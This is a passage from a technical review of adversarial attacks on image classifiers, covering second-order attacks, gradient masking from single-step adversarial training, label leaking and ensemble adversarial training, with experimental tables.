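| RWRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.60% | 71.61% | 71.56% | 71.34% |
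| Mixing, CIFAR-10 | 74.96% | 69.55% | 69.52% | 69.49% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% |
| Mixing, ImageNet | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% |

The CIFAR-10 network called Mixing had the highest accuracy of the ten tested when the attack used cross-entropy, but came third with any of the other three losses. Cross-entropy was weaker than DLR on all 18 CIFAR networks but stronger on 8 of the 11 ImageNet networks. The best of the older losses on one dataset may therefore not be the best on another.

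The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy on all 29 networks, by between 0.03 and 1.56 points, and its average advantage on ImageNet was 1.22 points. These results don't show that evaluators should use it everywhere, because Xie and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks. Both terms in its gradient vanish when the network is very confident, as the gradient of cross-entropy does. A softmax-based objective with nearly the same form often failed for Carlini and Wagner on an undefended MNIST network.

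Their results also support running both kinds of search. They paired their strongest single attack, which is based on the probability margin, with each of 16 others on the CIFAR-10 networks. The best partner was Auto-PGD aimed at nine target classes in turn. It lowered accuracy by a further 0.52 points on Mixing and by 0.05 to 0.23 points on the other nine networks.

### When the target is the point

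Targeted success is the right measure when the attacker needs a particular answer. Someone disguising malware needs the classifier to label it harmless, and a label for a different kind of malware doesn't help. Targeted and untargeted goals are the same when the classifier has only two classes, but they can differ greatly when it has many. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label from one breed to another, which few users would consider dangerous.

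For a fixed target class, robustness is the share of images that no allowed perturbation can cause the model to assign to that class. An image still counts as robust if a perturbation gets it misclassified as something else. For random targets, the result also depends on how the evaluator draws them, and it is a poor measure of how often an attacker could cause any misclassification at all.

Trying every target takes more computation as the number of classes grows. At 100 steps per target, it takes 900 gradients per image on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet, so evaluators usually limit the number of targets. AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses, combines an untargeted cross-entropy attack with targeted DLR and FAB attacks on nine classes. Nine classes are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but less than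 1% of them on ImageNet, so the same settings search ImageNet much less thoroughly.

Gowal and colleagues found a case where the attacker's goal affected the comparison between two networks. Both were ImageNet networks from a 2018 paper on feature denoising, trained against random targeted attacks at 16/255, and one had extra denoising blocks. The network with the extra blocks was more robust under random targeted attacks and untargeted PGD, but the two were level under MultiTargeted PGD. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising blocks reduced the number of wrong classes that an attack could reach. That would help against an attacker who needs a particular class. It would also make the remaining errors harder for untargeted PGD to find, without making the network more robust to an attacker who accepts any wrong class.

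## Attacks that use curvature: second-order adversaries

FGSM and PGD use only the slope of the loss, but the slope changes as an attack moves away from the image. The input Hessian $H$ describes that change, so an attack that uses it should be able to choose better steps. Some papers report that such attacks beat PGD, while others report that they are weaker than a single gradient step. Part of the disagreement arises because the term "second-order" covers quite different algorithms, and part arises from comparisons in which one attack used far more computation than the other.

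### What "second-order" can mean

Quasi-Newton attacks such as L-BFGS estimate curvature from how the gradient changed over previous steps, without evaluating the Hessian $H$. Other attacks multiply $H$ by chosen vectors, usually to find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. A third group builds a quadratic model of the loss around the image and solves it to find a step. The last two approaches overlap in practice because solving the model usually takes many multiplications by $H$.

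Multiplying $H$ by a vector $v$ doesn't require writing out $H$. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along $v$, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + \eta v, y) - \nabla_x L(x, y)}{\eta}$$

Suppose the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at the image and $(1.004, 1.001)$ after a move of $\eta = 0.001$ along $v = (1, 1)$. The difference divided by $\eta$ is $(4, 1)$, which approximates the Hessian-vector product. An attack normally has the gradient at $x$ already, so each product requires one extra gradient. Automatic differentiation can also compute the product exactly, by differentiating the single number $g^\top v$ with respect to the pixels while holding $v$ fixed.

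Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that $H$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching, which equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. Power iteration multiplies a random vector by $H$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. If two pixel directions are eigenvectors with curvatures 4 and 1, a vector that starts with equal components along them has components in the ratio 4 to 1 after one round and 16 to 1 after two.

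### The best step on a quadratic model

If an attack models the loss as quadratic, the best L2 step of length at most $r$ solves

$$\max_{\|d\|_2 \le r} \; q(d) = g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$$

At a maximum on the edge of the allowed ball, the slope of $q$, which is $g + Hd$, must point straight outwards. Otherwise the step could slide along the edge and gain more. So $g + Hd = \lambda d$ for some $\lambda \ge 0$, or

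$$(\lambda I - H)\, d = g$$

Several steps may satisfy this equation. The best one also has $\lambda$ at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of $H$. To see why, compare it with any other step $d'$. Substituting for $g$ and rearranging gives

$$q(d) - q(d') = \tfrac{1}{2}(d - d')^\top(\lambda I - H)(d - d') + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|d\|^2 - \|d'\|^2\big)$$

With $\lambda$ that large, the first term can't be negative. The second can't be either, because $d$ has the full length $r$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter $d$, so a binary search finds the $\lambda$ that gives length $r$.

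Along an eigenvector with curvature $h_i$, the best step has the component $g_i/(\lambda - h_i)$. The denominator is smallest where the curvature is highest, so the step favours sharply curved directions. A Newton-style step, $H^{-1}g$, has components $g_i/h_i$, so it favours directions with less curvature. This helps a minimiser avoid overshooting, but an attacker wants to move where the slope is getting steeper.

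Take $g = (1,1)$, curvatures of 4 and 1, and a step of length 1. Solving for $\lambda$ gives about 5.03.

| Step | Direction | Modelled gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style | (0.24, 0.97) | 1.80 |
| Gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.66 |
| Top eigenvector | (1, 0) | 3.00 |
| Best | (0.97, 0.25) | 3.12 |

The Newton-style step is almost the mirror image of the best one, and it gains less than ignoring curvature altogether.

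Two features of the example help explain why PGD is hard to beat. One is that curvature matters less over short distances. With a length of 0.1, the best step gains only about 0.5% more than the gradient step, compared with 17% at length 1. The other is that PGD picks up curvature without computing it, because on this model the gradient after a move of $d$ is $g + Hd$. Start with the gradient step, compute the new gradient, rescale it to length 1 and use that as the next perturbation. The gain goes from 2.66 to 3.07 and then to 3.12, which takes three gradients in total. (The search has settled when the new gradient is parallel to $d$, which is the equation for the best step.)

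No similar formula exists for an L-infinity budget. Maximising a quadratic over a box is computationally hard in general, so L-infinity attacks usually compute an L2 direction and then take its signs or clip it.

### The Hessian of a ReLU network

*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proves two properties of $H$ for networks made of convolutional, fully connected and batch normalisation layers with ReLUs, using the cross-entropy loss. $H$ is positive semidefinite at almost every image, meaning that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, and its rank is at most the number of classes.

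The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the pixels. Let $J$ be the table of their slopes, with one row per class, and $e_y$ a list with 1 in the true class's place and 0 elsewhere. The logits have no curvature inside a region, so all the curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm:

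$$g = J^\top (p - e_y), \qquad H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J$$

Now take any direction $v$ and let $u = Jv$ be the rates at which the logits change along it. Then

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2$$

which is the variance of the rates when each class has weight $p_i$. A variance is never negative. The rank is in fact at most one less than the number of classes, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities alone. On CIFAR-10, then, at most nine of the 3,072 independent directions have any curvature.

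With only two classes, the loss curves only along the gradient. The best step, the Newton-style step and the gradient step all point in the same direction, so using $H$ does not change the direction of the attack.

None of this makes the loss convex. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of two step functions, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists. A margin of $|x|$, which two ReLUs can compute, is closer to a real network. Its loss, $\log(1 + e^{-|x|})$, curves upwards everywhere except at $x = 0$, where the second derivative doesn't exist. But the loss is 0.69 at $x = 0$ and only 0.31 at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, and a convex function can't have a peak between two lower points.

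The peak is at a kink, and the Hessian on either side gives no information about it. Kinks are common over the distances that attacks cover. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs in a small CIFAR-10 network on or off, and changed which input was largest in 20.6% of its max-pooling units. PGD picks up these changes when it recomputes the gradient, but a quadratic model built at the original image can't predict them.

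### Testing the Newton-style step

Yao and colleagues tested attacks that replace the gradient $g$ with $H^{-1}g$. One attack took the sign of $H^{-1}g$, as FGSM does with $g$, and another rescaled it to a fixed L2 length. The table gives the accuracy of undefended networks. The L-infinity budget was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and the L2 budget was 2.8 on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
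|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| FGSM | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| FGSM, ten steps | 77.27% | 4.46% |
| Sign of $H^{-1}g$ | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| L2 gradient | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| L2 with $H^{-1}g$ | 33.21% | 22.93% |

In all four comparisons at the same norm and budget, the Newton-style step was 11 to 22 points weaker than a single gradient step. It also took more computation, because finding $H^{-1}g$ required an iterative solver. Yao and colleagues' claim that their second-order attacks looked good on MNIST holds only if the L2 version is compared with FGSM, which had a different budget, rather than with the L2 gradient attack.

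They attribute the poor CIFAR-10 results to numerical problems caused by the matrix's low rank, and add that an attack should head for the decision boundary instead of just maximising the loss. The formulas for $g$ and $H$ suggest a third reason. The equation $Hd = g$ holds if the step lowers the true class's logit by $1/p_y$ and leaves the others unchanged, up to a constant added to every logit. So the full Newton-style step lowers the margin over every rival class by the same amount, although the attack needs only one rival to overtake the true class.

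Lowering the margins equally can make a step much less effective. Suppose moving one pixel by 1 lowers the margin over class 2 by 1, and moving another pixel by 1 lowers the margin over class 3 by only 0.1. To lower both margins equally, the attack must move the second pixel ten times as far as the first. A step of length 1 then lowers both margins by about 0.1, whereas moving only the first pixel would lower the margin over class 2 by 1.

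The MNIST column needs some caution because ten steps of FGSM left accuracy 17 points higher than one step did, which suggests badly chosen settings, such as steps too short to use the whole budget. The original tables also have rows for adversarially trained networks, but those rows report transfer attacks, with images computed on the undefended network. For instance, one CIFAR-10 network's 63.88% accuracy on ten-step FGSM images doesn't measure its accuracy against FGSM run on its own gradients.

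The same paper found that low curvature at the test images was not associated with robustness. The researchers trained one CIFAR-10 architecture with different batch sizes, the number of images the network processes between weight updates. On test images, the network trained with batches of 512 had an average gradient norm of 10.4 and a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 100. With batches of 32, the values were 23.6 and 235. The flatter network was still easier to fool. Its accuracy under FGSM at 0.02 was 12.94%, compared with 31.23% for the other network.

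### When the gradient vanishes

Curvature should be most useful where the gradient is zero and so gives no direction. The equation for the best step $d$ then becomes $Hd = \lambda d$, and the best step is along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

This problem is built into virtual adversarial training, which *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced. The method trains a network to give similar probabilities for nearby inputs, and it doesn't need labels. It looks for the perturbation $r$ that most changes the network's output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities at $x$ and at $x + r$. That divergence is zero at $r = 0$ and never negative, so its gradient at $r = 0$ is always zero and gives FGSM no direction to follow.

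The method therefore runs power iteration from a random direction. Because the gradient at $r = 0$ is zero, the finite-difference formula needs only the gradient at the displaced point, so each round requires only one gradient computation. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a single round was enough for high performance on several benchmarks. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) also uses a single round to perturb radio signals during training.

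The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ give the same value of $v^\top H v$. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that the real divergence can still differ between $v$ and $-v$, and recommends trying both. The sign matters even more if the gradient isn't quite zero. In the two-pixel example, a unit step along the top eigenvector gains 3 in one direction and 1 in the other.

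Sometimes the curvature vanishes along with the gradient. In a confident ReLU network, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks with the probabilities of the other classes, and the curvature shrinks too because the formula for $H$ contains the same probabilities. Computing second derivatives of the same loss therefore doesn't restore the signal, unlike rescaling the logits or changing the loss function.

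A smooth loss can also have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, note that an attack following the gradient can't distinguish a saddle point from a maximum. The Hessian can, because a positive eigenvalue indicates a direction in which the loss rises. This probably wouldn't help often in practice, since a search from a random start rarely lands exactly on a saddle point.

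### Li and colleagues' attack

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the most dramatic claim for a second-order attack in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They argued that adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the top eigenvector of the Hessian becomes the right direction for an attack. Their attack estimates that direction, takes a step, projects back into the perturbation budget and repeats.

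They tested it on MNIST networks trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. The table shows accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 4. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. Ensemble training uses adversarial examples from other networks.

| Training | PGD | Second-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.8% | 0.0% |
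| TRADES | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Ensemble | 65.3% | 65.8% |

PGD missed adversarial examples for almost every image the first network classified correctly, so any L2 robustness claimed from the PGD result was false. However, a budget of 4 permits visible changes to a digit, and at a budget of 2 the new attack left accuracy at 41.04%.

It is less clear that curvature produced the result. To reduce randomness, Li and colleagues averaged the gradient over images with added Gaussian noise $d$, using $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L(x + d, y)]$ as their direction. On a quadratic loss, the gradient at $x + d$ is $g + Hd$. The noise has mean zero, so the curvature term $Hd$ averages to zero, leaving $g$, the gradient at $x$. With a finite number of draws, a little of the curvature term survives by chance. In general, the average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, so the attack amounts to PGD on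 that smoothed loss.

Blurring would help if the obstacle was kinks like the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their PGD-trained MNIST network. Noise pushes some pixels past the cutoff, so the average includes their gradients. Li and colleagues saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10. They suggest that its larger images make it harder for training to produce a misleadingly flat loss, but the threshold explanation also fits.

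The paper's table also doesn't report how many gradients each attack computes. Averaging over noise multiplies the gradients per step by the number of draws, so a fair control would give PGD the same total number of gradients, spread over restarts. A second control, PGD with a little random noise and no averaging, would show whether the noise or the averaging matters.

### Hessian-free attacks

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, also use the direction $H^{-1}g$, but with a better solver. Their approximation $d$ is a combination of $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on, which together span a Krylov subspace. They compute these products by finite differences and use GMRES, a standard method, to find the coefficients that make $Hd$ as close as possible to $g$.

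The derivation by Qian and colleagues has a sign error. Setting the slope of their quadratic model to zero gives $d = -H^{-1}g$, but their formula omits the minus sign. Where all the curvature is positive, $-H^{-1}g$ is the model's minimum, the worst point for an attacker. Without the minus sign, the step does go uphill there, but the derivation doesn't show that it is a particularly good uphill step. As theoretical support, they also present a bound on the gap between their attack and the best possible one, but any two perturbations within the budget satisfy this bound, even if one is random.

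The experiments are more favourable. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. SOAR is a defence that trains against a second-order approximation of the worst-case loss.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Hessian-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
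| Hessian-free examples | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |

On the first two networks, the Hessian-free attack found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. It did worse than AutoAttack on the other two, although Qian and colleagues acknowledge this only for SOAR. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 40.31%, compared with 48.66% under AutoAttack.

Qian and colleagues say that their attack converges in fewer than 4 iterations, whereas PGD takes 7 or 20. But at the precision they recommend, each iteration uses between 65 and 117 Krylov dimensions on CIFAR-10, and every dimension needs at least one additional gradient. Four iterations therefore take roughly 260 to 470 gradients, compared with 20 for the PGD attack in the table. That is still far fewer than AutoAttack can use on an image that stays correctly classified. The comparison with PGD would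 be more informative if PGD had the same number of gradients and a logit-based loss.

The dimension counts are also odd given the rank of $H$. If it is nine or less, repeatedly multiplying $g$ by $H$ stays within a nine-dimensional space, and GMRES should finish within nine rounds. It needs 65, which suggests that the finite differences aren't measuring the theorem's Hessian. The cause could be rounding error, since the recommended $\eta$ is at most $10^{-5}$, or kinks between the two images. Either would make the algorithm search a wider set of directions than the theory describes, which might help the attack without making it second-order in any useful sense.

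Some of the reported numbers also need checking. The SOAR-trained ResNet18 has the same clean accuracy (87.95%) and PGD accuracy (56.06%) in the MNIST results as in the CIFAR-10 results, which looks like a copying mistake. An undefended MNIST network scored only 0.07% under FGSM at 8/255 (about 0.03), while the one Yao and colleagues tested kept 60.37% at 0.1, about three times that budget. Until someone reproduces the results on public networks, the lead over AutoAttack is weak evidence for using $H^{-1}g$.

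### BFGS on a few pixels

An attack can feasibly store curvature if it changes only a small part of the image. A full Hessian for a colour image with $3 \times 256 \times 256$ values would take 144 gigabytes of memory, but a Hessian for 1,000 of those values takes about 4 megabytes. *LP-BFGS Attack* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) uses this saving in memory to run the complete BFGS method, with no limit on its memory of past steps.

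The attack first ranks the pixel values by Integrated Gradients, which scores each one by adding up its gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one. It then optimises only the highest-ranked values. In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same pixel values, also for 200 iterations.

The results with 1,000 values on an ImageNet network are:

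| Attack | Loss | Success rate | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-BFGS | Cross-entropy | 97.60% | 12.75 |
| LP-BFGS | Margin | 83.87% | 2.69 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Margin | 96.17% | 1.86 |

The first row supports the paper's claim of a slightly higher success rate, but the perturbations are almost seven times as long. When both attacks use the margin loss, BFGS succeeds less often and still needs larger perturbations. The higher success rate evidently comes from cross-entropy, probably because optimizing it keeps changing the image after it has crossed the boundary.

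For the same number of iterations, LP-BFGS with cross-entropy took 5.55 milliseconds per image and Carlini–Wagner took 1.34, so Carlini–Wagner could have run about four times as many iterations in the same time. LP-BFGS did better when very few pixel values could be changed. With a limit of 20 on a CIFAR-10 network, LP-BFGS with the margin loss succeeded on 59.58% of images, compared with 55.46% for Carlini–Wagner, but its average distortion was again larger (0.8 against 0.5).

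### Curvature as a starting point

The best-controlled evidence that curvature helps attacks, though also the most modest, comes from Lee and Chandrakasan. They used curvature only to choose where PGD starts, and counted the gradients this took. They had noticed that a CIFAR-10 network with excessive weight decay resisted short attacks. Its accuracy was 7.11% under five steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture without weight decay.

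One variant runs a single round of power iteration and starts PGD in the resulting direction. Another gets the starting direction from one BFGS update instead. Both use two gradient evaluations to find the starting direction and three for PGD steps, for the same total of five as plain PGD.

| Attack with five gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD from a random start | 7.11% |
| PGD from an approximate top eigenvector | 4.82% |
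| PGD from a BFGS direction | 3.60% |

Both starts beat plain PGD for the same amount of computation, so curvature helped here. But 100 steps of plain PGD brought accuracy below 0.1%, and 100 gradients is an ordinary number for an evaluation. This result, from one network, supports curvature-based starts mainly when very few gradients can be computed.

Adversarial training has to attack every image in every pass through the data, which limits how many gradients it can compute for each image. Recent work on curvature has concentrated on this setting. *SORA* (2026) attacks each training image with one gradient step from a random point. Updating the weights requires another backward pass at the attacked image, and that pass can also provide a second input gradient with little extra computation. SORA compares the two gradients to keep a running measure of how far the loss is from linear. Testing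 a network doesn't involve updating its weights, so an evaluator would need an extra backward pass to get the second gradient.

Training papers can also report running time more carefully. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) converts its running time into PGD steps. Its method takes 12.7 seconds per pass through MNIST, about as long as training with 2.8 PGD steps, so it is faster than PGD training only when PGD uses three or more steps. The paper makes no claims beyond MNIST. If attack papers reported the same conversion, readers could see whether a second-order step was worth its running time.

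### Certificates from curvature bounds

A bound on curvature can also prove that no adversarial example lies nearby. Suppose the margin over a rival is $m$, its gradient has L2 norm $G$, and no direction has curvature below $-K$ anywhere. After a move of length $r$, the margin is at least

$$m - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2$$

and the answer can't change to that rival while this is positive. With $m = 1$ and $G = 2$, a linear margin ($K = 0$) would be safe up to $r = 0.5$. If $K$ is 2 the guarantee shrinks to 0.41, and if $K$ is 20 it shrinks to 0.23.

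Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, obtain stronger guarantees by convex optimisation. The idea resembles the penalty in the L-BFGS attack. Choose a weight $c$ and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, m(x + \delta)$$

Half the squared length contributes a curvature of 1 in every direction, and the margin term contributes at least $-cK$. If $c$ is at most $1/K$, the sum is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the solution also lies exactly on the boundary, where the margin is zero, it is the closest adversarial example. Any other adversarial $\delta'$ has a margin of zero or less, so half its squared length is at least the value of the sum at $\delta'$. That value is at least the minimum, which equals half the solution's squared length because the margin there is zero.

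In those cases, a single calculation gives both an attack and a proof that no attack can succeed with less distortion. Singla and Feizi found provably closest adversarial points for 44.17% of cases on a two-layer MNIST network, 22.59% with three layers and 19.53% with four. In the remaining cases, the calculation still gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion.

The method needs a computable bound $K$ for the whole network, but in ordinary deep networks this bound can be so large that the guarantee becomes tiny. Singla and Feizi therefore penalise the bound during training. On networks trained this way, their certificates were significantly larger than those from CROWN, an earlier method that bounds slopes. The networks must also have smooth activation functions, because a ReLU's slope jumps at its kink and no finite $K$ bounds the curvature there.

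## When a high single-step score is false

FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at the original image, so a network can score well against it without being robust if that slope doesn't point toward an adversarial example. Training on single-step adversarial examples can produce such a network and is one of the most common causes of gradient masking.

Suppose an attack can change one pixel by $d$, with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeds if the margin is $1 - 5d$, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Now suppose that training bends the margin very close to the image:

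$$m(d) = \begin{cases} 0.8 - 5d & \text{for } d < -0.02 \\ 1 + 5d & \text{for } -0.02 \le d \le 0.02 \\ 1.2 - 5d & \text{for } d > 0.02 \end{cases}$$

The slope at $d = 0$ has changed sign, so FGSM moves to $d = -0.3$, where the margin is 2.3 and the image is further from misclassification than it was at the start. But the minimum distortion has only risen from 0.2 to 0.24, which is still well within the budget.

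### Two ways to lower the training loss

FGSM training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss on FGSM images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, L_\theta\big(x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y\big)$$

The perturbation depends on $\theta$ too, because FGSM computes it from the network's own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a low value in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. Or it can have a loss surface on which FGSM works badly:

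$$L_\theta(x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)$$

They call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. Both solutions do equally well on the training objective and on an evaluation that uses only FGSM. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

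The argument shows that the bad solution exists, but whether training finds it is an empirical matter. The first large-scale evidence came from ImageNet.

### Single-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 of them with adversarial versions. The attack used in training took a single signed step towards the class the network considered least likely. They drew a new limit on the change to each pixel for every image, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, because networks trained with one fixed limit became robust only at that limit.

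The test covered all 50,000 validation images. The two iterative attacks changed each pixel by one brightness level per iteration, with 20 iterations at the largest budget. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 78% for the ordinary network and 77% for the trained one.

| Attack | Network | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
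| | Trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| | Trained | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| | Trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Training raised accuracy against the single-step attack by 44 points at $\varepsilon = 16$, but it lowered accuracy against the untargeted iterative attack at every budget, by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

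The reversal shouldn't count as evidence that training made the network less robust. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the targeted iterative attack reduced the ordinary network to 0.7%, so the 25.9% from the untargeted attack was a very loose upper bound. The tighter bounds are 0.7% and 1.5%, which put both networks close to zero. (The least likely class was the worst target in Lee and Chandrakasan's tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, but here aiming at it worked far better than the untargeted search.)

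When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the number of filters, their adversarially trained network became almost as accurate on single-step adversarial images as on clean ones, but none of their networks came close to that under iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples didn't help, and they suggested that it might need much larger networks to work. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded with PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

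### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on the attacked images than on the originals.

| Attack for training and testing | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Single step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

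A network's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is always within the perturbation budget. We can therefore tell without running a second attack that 88.7%, which is above this network's clean accuracy, can't be its robust accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. The pattern is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies it after an attack that didn't.

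They also tried a version of FGSM that uses the network's predicted label instead of the true one. After 90,000 training steps, they tested several networks with ordinary FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8$. The FGSM-trained network scored 85.3%, the one trained with the predicted-label version 40.9%, and an ordinary network 37.9%. The two training attacks compute identical perturbations for any image the network classifies correctly, so the 44-point difference must come from the training images it got wrong, where only the true-label version adds information about the right answer.

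The effect is harder to notice on small problems. The MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM images leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, far fewer than the errors it made under attack.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other single-step method that uses the true label. They recommend using the predicted label instead, or a method that needs no label. This advice is sound, but it removes only the leak. A network still scored 73.9% against their least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label, while an iterative attack reduced it to 1.5%. Iterative attacks can safely use the true label. The leak disappeared when these attacks generated the test images, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

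### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues tested the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, and found that its loss was sharply curved close to each image. A single step reached 19% of the loss of a strong iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% on Kurakin's network. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so on Kurakin's network they were almost unrelated. The gradient's average norm was larger on that network (0.17 against 0.10), so the problem was the gradient's direction and not a vanishing gradient.

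If the misleading slope is confined to a small area around the image, an attack can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' randomised FGSM spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a step with a random sign for each pixel, and the rest on an ordinary signed step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(n), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big)$$

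where $n$ is random Gaussian noise. The attack still computes only one gradient.

On a perfectly linear loss, the randomised attack would be weaker than FGSM. The random step doesn't raise the loss on average, so with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ the expected increase is half of what FGSM achieves. If the randomised attack does better than FGSM, the gradient at the original image must be a poor predictor of how the loss changes nearby.

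The table gives accuracies on 10,000 ImageNet images, calculated from the error rates in the paper. The budget is 16/256, and all the attacks target the least likely class.

| Network | Clean | Single step | Random, then single step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, trained | 78.0% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
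| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 80.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

The random step cut the adversarially trained Inception v3 network's accuracy by 38 points. On that network, the attack with a random first step also beat one that took two gradient steps from the original image. The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, so even without adversarial training the loss is somewhat less smooth very near the data.

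Training on the randomised attack doesn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST, and it reached over 90% accuracy under randomised FGSM but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Attacks from other networks

A perturbation computed on a different network doesn't depend on the target's gradients, so masking them doesn't protect against it. The trained Inception v3 network was 73.4% accurate under a single-step attack computed from its own gradients, but only 63.7% accurate under one transferred from an Inception v4 network. Full access should help an attacker, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack must be missing adversarial examples.

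Single-step perturbations made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 network was 60.8% accurate on perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3 and 68.9% accurate on perturbations from the adversarially trained one. This supports the degenerate-minimum explanation over the simpler one that the network just memorises how to handle its training attack, because memorising would leave the perturbations as harmful to other networks as before.

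Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't alter. The two ways of measuring then disagreed about whether this helped:

| Inception v3 training | Own single-step attack | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
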